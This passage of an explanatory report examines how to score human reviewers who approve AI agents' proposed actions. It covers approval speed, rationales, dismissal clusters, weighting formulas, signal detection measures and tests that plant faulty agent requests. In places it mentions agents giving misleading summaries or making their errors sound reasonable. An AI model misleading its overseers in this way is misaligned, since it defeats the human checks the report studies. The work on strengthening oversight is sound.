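Fast approvals, thin rationales and clusters of dismissals can each have an innocent explanation. The main reason to combine these signals is that an innocent explanation is less plausible for a reviewer who shows all three than for one who is only quick. There appears to be no published index that combines them, and no validated index of any kind for automation bias at approval gates. Several researchers have proposed measures that such an index could use.

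### Measures that already exist

Besides approval times, edits and rejections, Hsu and colleagues suggest that banks look at whether the prompt names the resource an action would affect. They also suggest planting wrong proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists seven conditions for useful human review of AI in software security and gives an indicator for each. One is competence, which Ghanem would measure by how many planted faults a reviewer catches without help. Others include whether the reviewer has enough time (median review time compared with the time available) and whether they record a judgment before seeing the machine's. For vigilance, Ghanem compares how often people override the machine with how often it is wrong, and argues that someone who never overrides a fallible machine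 isn't reviewing. This claim is too strong for short records. If 3% of recommendations are wrong, there is a 54% chance that a run of 20 contains no errors, so a careful reviewer may have nothing to override. Over 200 recommendations, the chance falls to 0.2%.

Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, takes a more direct approach. Before people approve an action, they type a prediction of what the agent is about to do, which Sabri compares with what it did. Someone could pass this test by paraphrasing the agent's description if the description is true, but Sabri's planted misbehaviors include misleading summaries, which would expose anyone who relied on the summary alone. Sabri also tracks false rejections by counting how often people flag harmless requests.

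Test publishers and cloud companies give similar advice. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a system for checking AI-written exam questions. The system tracks how fast reviewers work, how many questions they pass, and how they judge questions of known quality mixed in with the rest. Reviewers who pass everything may get more training. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises customers to log who approved each action, when and why, and to look for patterns that suggest fatigue, but it doesn't give a formula for finding them.

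Ghanem's paper is conceptual, Hsu's draft doesn't test its indicators on reviewers, and Sabri's abstract gives no results. The closest thing to a tested measure comes from medicine. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), analyzed about 15,000 decisions by more than 300 clinicians in four studies. The clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often wrong advice changed a correct diagnosis (*d*) and how often the clinician kept the correct diagnosis despite wrong advice (*k*). With *N* decisions in total, their automation bias metric is

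[*d* / (*N* − *d*)] × [(*N* − *k*) / *k*].

Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, wrong advice misleads a clinician 20 times and fails to mislead them 80 times. The metric is (20 / 980) × (920 / 80) ≈ 0.23. Campagner and colleagues treat values below or close to 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, but this clinician abandoned a correct answer in a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong. A value of 1 means that wrong advice misleads the person half the time, which would be disastrous for someone approving changes to a production database. The four studies gave values from 0.02 for knee scans to 0.30 for heart traces. A value of 0.30 implies that clinicians abandoned more than a fifth of their correct diagnoses when wrong advice contradicted them.

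The paper's Influence Index measures how much closer people move to the AI, whether or not it is right:

agreement of final answers with the AI − agreement of first answers with the AI,

where both figures are corrected for chance agreement. It was highest for spinal X-rays (0.27) and about zero for the knee scans.

These metrics, like the simpler 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues reported for pathologists, require a judgment the person made before seeing the advice. Approval logs don't contain one, but a team could collect it for a sample of requests by describing the task and asking the reviewer what they would do. This would work better for choices such as which access role to grant than for commands, because a developer may have no opinion about which command to run until the agent proposes one.

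### What the score should measure

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide to building indices. The OECD wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose COIN Tool implements many of the handbook's recommendations. The handbook is about scores that rank countries, but scoring reviewers involves most of the same choices. Because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured," it starts with defining what the index is meant to measure.

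An index made from approval logs can't measure automation bias, since the logs don't show which recommendations were wrong. It can more realistically measure how often a reviewer decides on high-risk requests without checking them. The definition should also specify the period and whether the score describes a person, a team or a gate. If everyone is careless at one gate and careful at another, the first gate is probably the problem.

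The OECD warns against mixing inputs and outputs, such as research spending and the number of new products, in an index meant to measure performance. A catch rate is an output of checking, while a long approval time is at best a sign that checking happened. Keeping catch rates out of the index avoids mixing the two and leaves catch rates available as an independent test of whether the index works.

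For the three signals, a team could use these shares, with 0 as the best score and 1 as the worst:

| Signal | Share that counts as risk |
|---|---|
| Speed | High-risk approvals that took less than the reading floor |
| Rationale | High-risk approvals with a rationale below level 3 |
| Clustering | Dismissals in clusters that a faulty agent run doesn't explain |

### Effects of inattention or parts of a definition

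Before combining the signals, the team has to decide how they relate to what it wants to measure. They may all be effects of inattention, since someone who isn't reading approves quickly, writes boilerplate and clears items in batches. Or they may be separate parts that together define poor reviewing. A restaurant's hygiene rating, for example, might cover clean surfaces, safe storage and pest control, even if a kitchen's performance on one is a poor predictor of its performance on the others.

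If the signals are effects of what the index measures, they should rise and fall together. Each is then an imperfect measure of the same thing, so averaging them cancels some of the error, and losing one makes the score noisier without changing its meaning. If the signals are parts of what the index measures, they don't have to be correlated, and dropping one changes what the score means. Averaging them is then a judgment about how much good performance on one part makes up for bad performance on another, not a way to reduce error.

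Cronbach's alpha, which the OECD discusses as a measure of internal consistency, helps to check the first possibility. For *n* signals on the same scale with an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three signals with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.75, which reasonably supports averaging them as effects of a shared cause. With an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is only 0.25, and the average would mostly reflect what is specific to each signal. A low alpha is not a reason against combining signals that are separate parts of what the index measures. The handbook leaves the distinction between effects and causes to future editions, so a team can't tell which kind of signal it has by following the handbook's steps.

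A high correlation can also be misleading. Typing a long reason before clicking "approve" increases approval time, so speed and rationale would be correlated even if neither reflected how carefully the reviewer read the request. Ending the time measurement when the reviewer starts to type avoids this.

The speed and rationale signals are plausibly both effects of not reading. Clustered dismissals fit less well, because faulty agents cause many of the clusters, and a person who dismisses items in bulk may still approve carefully. A team should combine speed and rationale only if they are correlated in its data, and should probably use clusters to decide which dismissals to reread. If it wants all three in the score, it has to treat them as parts of the score rather than effects of one cause, and justify the trade-offs between them.

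### Making the reviewers comparable

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A score that ignores these differences will partly measure how work was assigned. Suppose two reviewers behave identically, each approving 60% of routine requests and 10% of dangerous ones faster than the reading floor. One handles 90 routine and 10 dangerous requests, and the other handles 10 routine and 90 dangerous ones.

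| | Mostly routine work | Mostly dangerous work |
|---|---|---|
| Fast routine approvals | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Fast dangerous approvals | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Raw share of fast approvals | 55% | 15% |
| Share for an equal mix of both | 35% | 35% |

The last row applies each person's two rates to the same hypothetical mix of work, which removes the false difference. Using only high-risk requests, as in the definitions above, is a simpler way to remove it but leaves fewer decisions to count. High-risk requests still differ in type and length, so a team with enough data should adjust for those too.

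Missing data can cause a worse error. A reviewer who approves everything has no dismissals and therefore no clusters. If the software records the missing clustering score as 0, a reviewer with 0.9 on both speed and rationale gets an average of 0.60. Leaving clustering out gives 0.90, which much better describes someone who approves everything unread. Recording a 0 here fills in a missing value, a practice that the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, quoted by the OECD, called "both seductive and dangerous".

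A blank rationale belongs at level 0 if the gate required a reason. If the gate didn't require one, the approval shouldn't count either way.

The three shares already run from 0 to 1, but equal shares aren't necessarily equally bad. It may be normal for 30% of rationales to fall below level 3, while approving 30% of high-risk requests too fast to read them would be alarming. Rescaling is meant to correct this. A common method, called min-max, gives the best person in the group 0 and the worst person 1:

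score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The table shows what happens to a team of three when a very careless fourth reviewer joins. The last column uses a fixed scale, where 0% scores 0 and 50% or more scores 1.

| Approvals below the floor | Min-max, team of three | Min-max, team of four | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
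| 8% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 80% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reviewer at 8% goes from the worst possible score to nearly the best without doing anything differently. Standardizing measures each person's distance from the team's average, so if everyone becomes equally careless over the year, nobody's score changes. The fixed scale avoids both problems. Its end points are a matter of judgment, so the team should set them before looking at anyone's results.

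### Weights

Suppose that Reviewer A scores 0.9 on speed, 0.2 on rationale and 0.1 on clustering, and Reviewer B scores 0.4 on each. With equal weights, A's index is

(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40,

which is the same as B's. If speed counts double, A's index rises to (2 × 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.525. If rationale counts double instead, it falls to 0.35. B stays at 0.40 in every case, because a weighted average of three equal numbers is always that number. A can therefore look worse than B, better or the same, depending only on the weights.

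Most composite indices use equal weights. The OECD points out that this can hide the lack of any evidence for the weights, and that it still treats every measure as equally important. Equal weights can also favor whatever is measured most often. If a team measures speed in three ways and rationale in one, weighting the four measures equally gives speed three quarters of the total weight.

Correlated signals raise a similar problem. If two signals measure the same thing, it gets their combined weight. One response is to reduce the weight of both, but the OECD is cautious about doing this automatically. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they arguably measured different things. Correlation is desirable among signals that are effects of inattention, and it leads to double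 counting only when it has another source, such as the time it takes to type a reason.

Statistical methods such as factor analysis can derive weights from the correlations between signals. This makes sense if the signals are effects of a common cause, because a signal that closely follows the shared pattern deserves more weight than a noisy one. These methods don't work if the signals are uncorrelated, and they can't measure how harmful a fast approval is compared with a poor rationale. If the signals are separate parts of what the index measures, people have to choose the weights. In one method from the handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the signals. Security staff, managers and reviewers would probably divide them differently, and wide disagreement is a good reason not to publish a single ranking.

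### How to average

In an ordinary average, a good score on one signal makes up for a bad score on another at a constant rate. With equal weights, A could cancel a rise of 0.1 in speed risk with a fall of 0.1 in clustering risk, whatever the starting levels. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, so the lowest score has more influence. For A, it gives

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.26.

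B's remains 0.40, so A now looks clearly better. The result reverses if one first turns each risk score into a quality score by subtracting it from 1. A's quality scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the index, converted back to risk, is

1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.58.

Both versions are geometric means of the same data. The lowest numbers in the first are A's best results, which pull the index towards safety, while the lowest number in the second is A's worst result, which pulls the index towards danger.

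| Formula | A | B | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| Average, double weight on speed | 0.525 | 0.40 | A |
| Average, double weight on rationale | 0.35 | 0.40 | B |
| Geometric mean of risk | 0.26 | 0.40 | B |
| Geometric mean of quality, converted back | 0.58 | 0.40 | A |
| Worst single signal | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |

The geometric mean of risk is a poor choice for an approval gate because a single zero cancels out every other signal. The person with 0.9 on speed, 0.9 on rationale and a recorded 0 on clustering would get an index of 0, the best possible score, despite two very bad signals.

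Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, uses the safer direction. Sarker rates a company's AI decision system on six qualities, including human oversight, takes their geometric mean, and then lowers the result for unresolved risks. A company with no human oversight scores zero however good its governance is. Sarker tested the formula only on simulated data, which illustrates how it behaves but doesn't show that it identifies bad oversight in practice.

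The geometric mean of quality has its own drawback, because it magnifies small errors in quality scores near zero. If A's speed risk were 0.95 instead of 0.90, the index would rise from 0.58 to 0.67, while the ordinary average would rise by less than 0.02. That is a large change to base on a few approvals, especially if the reading floor is slightly wrong.

Which formula to use depends on what A's mixed scores mean. If the signals are effects of inattention, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 are three conflicting measurements of it. Perhaps A is an expert who recognizes most requests, or an AI wrote A's rationales. An ordinary average is a reasonable guess until someone finds out why the scores conflict. If the signals are instead parts of what the index measures, A has a real fault in one of them, and the geometric mean of quality reflects that better. If well-written rationales should never excuse approving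 dangerous actions unread, neither average is suitable. The team should instead set a separate limit for each signal and treat any breach as a reason to examine the reviewer's decisions.

### Testing how much the choices matter

The OECD recommends recalculating an index under different reasonable choices to see whether the results hold. For reviewers A and B, we can do this exactly by treating every set of three weights that add up to 1 as equally likely. With an ordinary average, A looks worse than B in 45% of the sets. With the geometric mean of risk, A looks worse in 20%, and with the geometric mean of quality, in 70%. We therefore can't tell from the data alone which reviewer is worse, and changing the type of average can matter as much as changing the weights.

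Some comparisons depend less on the choice of formula. A third reviewer who scored 0.5 on every signal would look worse than B under every formula in the table, because they are worse than B on each signal. A team could report only the rankings that hold under most reasonable formulas and treat the rest as ties.

The scores are also uncertain. Suppose that each reviewer's speed and rationale scores come from 20 high-risk approvals and their clustering score from 10 dismissals. A's 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 then stand for 18 of 20, 4 of 20 and 1 of 10. With equal weights, and treating each decision as independent, the standard error is about 0.05 for A's index and 0.07 for B's. The indices would have to differ by about 0.17 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The required difference is probably larger, because dismissals in the same cluster aren't independent. Reporting an index to three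 decimal places, such as A's 0.525, would imply far more precision than the evidence supports.

### One score or three

The three signals fit in one row of a table, so there is very little need to combine them just to make them easier to take in. Supporters of a single score argue that people can't take in many numbers at once. Mazziotta (2024), in slides from Italy's national statistics institute, makes this case on the grounds that the human eye can't see more than three dimensions. The argument has some force for a country index, which may combine dozens of indicators.

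A single score is more useful when there are many reviewers. A company with 400 reviewers can't read everyone's decisions, and a rough index is a quick way to choose whose to read first. It can also show whether reviewing across the company is changing over time, provided the formula and the mix of work stay the same. If the signals are effects of inattention, their average should predict a reviewer's catch rate better than any one of them, and a team can test this.

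According to the OECD, opponents of composite indices object mainly to arbitrary weights. The OECD also warns that a single score can hide a serious failing and make the right remedy harder to find. For example, A and B both score 0.40 with equal weights, but the score doesn't show that they need different responses. Someone should look at what A approved so quickly, while B might need a lighter workload or better information in the prompts.

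Most existing proposals keep their measures separate. Yan separately reported how often people approved overreach and how often they approved required actions, since combining the two would have required deciding how many blocked tasks one privacy violation is worth. Hsu and colleagues state that their profile of an agent is "not a scalar score". They also set minimum conditions, and a high average can't make up for failing a critical one.

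A small team is better off reporting the three signals separately, along with the number of decisions behind each and the limits that would trigger a closer look. A large organization may also want an index, but only to decide whose decisions to read first. Whoever reads them should see the separate signals and the requests themselves. The organization should also reread some decisions by reviewers with good scores, because otherwise it won't find the careless reviewers the index misses.

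## Testing the index against planted errors

The speed score depends on how long a request stays open, so a reviewer who reads the request elsewhere can score badly, and one who leaves it open without reading it can score well. Changing the index's weights can't reveal either error because every version uses the same logs. Testing the index requires checking it against whether reviewers rejected recommendations known to be wrong.

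Real errors rarely provide enough of this information. Teams often discover a wrong approval late or never, and they are more likely to discover one that did damage. Experts can reread old approvals, but if 1% of them were wrong, they would have to reread about 2,000 to find 20 errors. With a planted error, the team knows from the start that the request is wrong. Anthropic's dangerous-command study planted one command per tester, so it could only measure the catch rate of a group.

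### How to plant errors

The best planted errors are modeled on mistakes the agent has already made, which a team can find in incident reports and reversed changes. The planted errors should vary in how hard they are to catch.

| Difficulty | Planted request | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Asked to clear a temporary folder, the agent proposes deleting the whole project | Reading the command |
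| Medium | Asked for read access to billing data, it proposes a role with administrator rights | Looking up the role |
| Hard | Asked to remove unused tables, it includes one that only an annual report reads | Searching a year of query logs |

A miss counts as automation bias only if the reviewer could have found the contrary evidence. The role in the second example should therefore be real, so that the reviewer can look up what it permits. Someone who knows the system should try to find each error without time pressure, and the team should drop any error that person can't find.

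Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a migration plan without a backup step. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. People may have different blind spots, but a test without omissions can't show whether they miss them too.

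The gate has to block the planted action whatever the reviewer decides, then display the agent's real request so that work can continue. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took similar precautions when they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a Boston hospital's normal screening queue over nine months. They gave the cases fictitious names and matching records, and kept the results out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned then that the case was a test. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, yet none reported recognizing an inserted case. Reviewers can therefore know that tests happen without knowing when, and choosing the moments at random keeps them from guessing.

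The test also needs sound requests, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that flagged every sentence could have scored 100. Ghanem recommends including flawless controls that match the planted faults. A good match for the administrator role would be an equally unfamiliar role that grants only the permissions the task requires. If the sound requests were all routine file searches, a reviewer could score well by rejecting anything with an unfamiliar name.

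Each reviewer should get planted errors with the same mix of difficulty. The team then calculates the index from ordinary requests only and checks whether reviewers with worse scores catch fewer planted errors. It should settle the formula before anyone sees the catch rates. If it instead chooses the weights that best fit those rates, it needs a new set of planted errors to test the weights.

### Detecting errors and being ready to reject

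A reviewer can catch many planted errors by judging well or simply by rejecting many recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates good judgment from a tendency to reject. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which people search for cues that something is wrong.

Suppose that every request leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people with decision aids, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion (*c*) is the position of the threshold. Both follow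 from the catch rate *C* and the false rejection rate *F*:

d′ = z(*C*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*C*) + z(*F*)] / 2,

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. For a reviewer who rejects 80% of wrong requests and 5% of sound ones,

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5,

and *c* is 0.4. A positive *c* here means a reluctance to reject.

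| Wrong requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.6 |

The reviewer who catches 95% of errors is no better at recognizing them than the one who catches 80% and rejects 5% of sound requests, only more willing to reject. The reviewer who rejects half of all sound requests also catches 80% of errors, but is much less able to tell errors from sound requests. The reviewer in the last row approves nearly everything, sound or not. By the same formula, Yan's participants who reviewed every action had a pooled d′ of about 1.8, though individuals may have differed considerably.

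Reluctance to reject isn't always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and finds that accepting more of it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. (That paper counts acceptances, so its *c* has the opposite sign.) *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to argue that two decision aids can produce equal performance while encouraging different strategies. At an approval gate, a reviewer with a good d′ and a high *c* can tell wrong requests from sound ones but approves when in doubt. Making rejection easier may help that reviewer. A reviewer whose d′ is near zero would benefit little from that change and needs more time, better information or more knowledge of the system.

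The index should therefore predict d′ as well as the catch rate, since random rejections raise the catch rate but leave d′ at zero.

Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, a common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of requests. Rejecting 20 of 20 planted errors then counts as 20.5 out of 21, or 98%.

### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

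[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 16 of 20, it runs from about 58% to 92%. A colleague who catches 12 of 20 may be just as good. If the false rejection rate of 5% also comes from only 20 sound requests, the interval for d′ runs from roughly 1.4 to 3.6.

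Measuring an 80% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 planted errors, and measuring it to within five points takes about 250. At one planted error per working day, the first estimate takes about three months and the second about a year.

Noisy catch rates also make a good index look worse than it is. Suppose reviewers' true catch rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. An index that predicted every true rate exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with rates measured from five planted errors per reviewer, and 0.82 with rates measured from 20. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be respectable, provided there are enough reviewers. With ten reviewers, the 95% interval around 0.5 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, so a small team can't validate an index by comparing people. It can instead pool everyone's decisions and test one signal at a time,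 such as by checking whether the team catches fewer planted errors when it decides faster than the reading floor.

Even an index that passes these tests will flag many careful people if careless ones are uncommon. If 10% of a company's 400 reviewers don't check the agent's recommendations, and the index flags 80% of them and 15% of the others, it will flag 32 careless reviewers and 54 careful ones.

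| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not check | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Check | 54 | 306 | 360 |
| Total | 86 | 314 | 400 |

Only 32 of the 86 flagged reviewers (37%) didn't check. If 2% of all reviewers didn't check, instead of 10%, only about 10% of flags would be correct. At the 10% rate, the index would have to flag no more than about 2% of careful reviewers, instead of 15%, for four out of five flags to be correct.

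A flag still raises the probability that a reviewer isn't checking from 10% to 37%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to under 3%. That is enough to decide who should get more planted errors. Twenty planted errors are too few to rank careful reviewers, but they easily separate a reviewer who catches 80% of errors from one who rejects 5% of all recommendations, right or wrong. The reviewer who rejects 5% would catch five or more of the 20 in about one test out of 400.

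### Activity and confidence in a coding study

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing log-based signals. The researchers planted errors in a coding agent's work and recorded nearly everything its overseers did. Initial interviews with 12 regular AI users had suggested that people often notice only afterwards that they accepted something without evaluating it.

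In the main study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the check but had a silent defect that violated one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Smart glasses recorded their gaze, a watch recorded their pulse and breathing, and the software logged keystrokes and cursor movements.

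Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as running extra tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after failures as after successes, and it stayed high in the second half of the study, after participants had seen their results from the first half.

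Nor was there a shortage of checking. The table follows the 71 tasks through the main route to a fix.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Took at least one step beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, but testing a canceled charge wouldn't have. In five tasks, participants had output on the screen that revealed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

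This is a problem for scoring rationales. Someone who writes "I ran three extra tests and all passed" has reported a check and its result, which earns level 3 on the rubric even if none of the tests could have exposed the error. Scorers would need to know the task well enough to judge whether a check was relevant to the risk. The finding gives some support to level 4, which requires the reviewer to state what result would have led to a rejection.

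The evidence on speed is more favorable. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of that difference must result from catching the defect, because repairing and retesting code takes time, whereas rejecting a request takes one click. Time was also a poor guide across tasks. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, averaging 6.1 minutes, but caught a defect in merging class times in only 1 of 12, averaging 8.7 minutes. An index that compares times on different kinds of request would have ranked these two tasks in the wrong order.

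Typing rate and cursor movement did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and neither gaze nor pulse was a reliable marker. Pauses were more informative. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. A log that uses activity as a measure of attention, or stops timing when typing stops, would omit the more useful signal.

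Self-ratings of thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect but missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. People with higher self-ratings did not check more than people with lower ones. An index is likewise more reliable when it compares reviewers with their own usual behavior.

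The study is small and covers six defects in short exercises, which one participant said felt low-stakes. It doesn't test clustered dismissals. Catch rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, and the researchers hadn't seen that spread in their pilot. If a team gives reviewers different planted errors, it could easily mistake a reviewer who got harder ones for a careless reviewer.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

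One objection to planted errors is that they make errors more common, and it is well established that people find common things more easily. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, researchers attribute this partly to people giving up the search sooner when targets are rare.

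Evans and colleagues found the same pattern among specialists. Radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases were cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half were cancers, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers and the other eight by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be chance. By the formulas above, *c* for these pooled rates fell from about 0.2 to −0.3, so readers became more willing to report a cancer. d′ rose from 1.4 to 1.8, but this increase is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since readers should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

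A quiz in which half of the requests are wrong would therefore exaggerate how many errors reviewers catch at work. The remedy is to plant only a few errors. The inserted cases in the hospital raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to matter. If an agent is wrong 3% of the time, replacing one request in 200 with a planted error raises the share of errors to about 3.5%. But if the agent is wrong once in 10,000 requests, planting at the same rate makes errors about 50 times as common, and the measured catch rate is probably too high. Comparisons between reviewers are less affected, because everyone gets planted errors at the same rate.

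The type of planted error also matters. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare T or O among similar letters and added trials that always contained a target. Students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. But when all the added targets were the same letter, students didn't get better at finding the other one. This was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often, as eye tracking in a further experiment showed. Reviewing commands is very different from searching for letters, but a team that plants only permission errors should expect its reviewers to get better at catching permission errors, and shouldn't assume that the catch rate applies to deletions.

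### Errors that look planted

Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. Many airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, which adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, sat at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would put it (for example, a gun on top of a small purse).

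Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An index only needs to compare reviewers, so it doesn't need the exact share of real errors that each would catch.

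The airport's results also suggest how to make better tests. Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. A command to wipe a disk would look similarly unrealistic while the agent is correcting spelling. A planted error should fit the task in progress and come with an explanation in the agent's usual style. The gate should not reveal the error, for instance by pausing for a second while it swaps the requests. Ghanem advises keeping the set of test items secret and replacing it regularly, which matters when team members talk to each other.

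Ghanem also proposes a ratio that can reveal whether planted errors are too easy:

share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses / share of planted errors that the reviewer misses.

If a team misses 20% of planted errors but 50% of the agent's own, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5. The planted errors may be too obvious, or the agent may make its own errors sound reasonable. Calculating the ratio requires rereading old decisions to find real errors, the laborious work that planting errors was meant to avoid. However, one estimate for the whole team is enough.

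### The cost in time and trust

Evans and colleagues found their procedure hard to set up because each case needed an invented patient with a history and records, but they thought it could become fairly unobtrusive as a routine. Reviewing one planted error and one sound control a day, at two minutes each, takes a reviewer only four minutes. Whoever writes the requests and keeps the set up to date does most of the work.

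It is harder to estimate how much planted errors would damage reviewers' trust. Reviewers may feel tricked, especially if they are waiting for the agent to finish a task of their own. Airport screeners seem to have responded well to planted threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners said that projected threats made the job more engaging, and airports that used the system detected more threats than airports that didn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, and screeners, unlike developers, are paid to look for threats.

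People who know about the tests may also start to distrust the agent. One participant in the coding study failed a task they had expected to pass, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Across the group, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% before participants saw their results to 51% afterwards, though practice may have contributed. More checking is welcome, but it means the tests change the behavior they measure. The controls will show whether reviewers also begin to reject more sound requests.

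The extra caution may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single round of tests won't keep reviewers alert for long.

Reviewers are more likely to accept the tests if the team tells them in advance that tests will occur and reveals each one as soon as they have decided. Becker and colleagues also recommend immediate feedback, particularly after a miss, because reviewers otherwise never learn that they missed something. The tests should stop during an outage, when time spent on a fake request delays repairs.

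## What happens when reviewers are managed by the score

Suppose an index predicts catch rates well, so a company starts using it in performance reviews. Its reviewers now have a reason to improve their scores, and careful checking is usually the slowest way to do that. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this applies to monitoring reviewers' behavior. They also warn that companies may collect data to support oversight but later use it to judge performance.

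The documented cases involve simpler targets. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. In Poland, advisers at job centers could override software that sorted job seekers into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

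There appear to be no published cases of reviewers gaming approval times, rationales or clusters of dismissals at an agent's approval gate, so any account of how they might do it is inference.

### How people could game each signal

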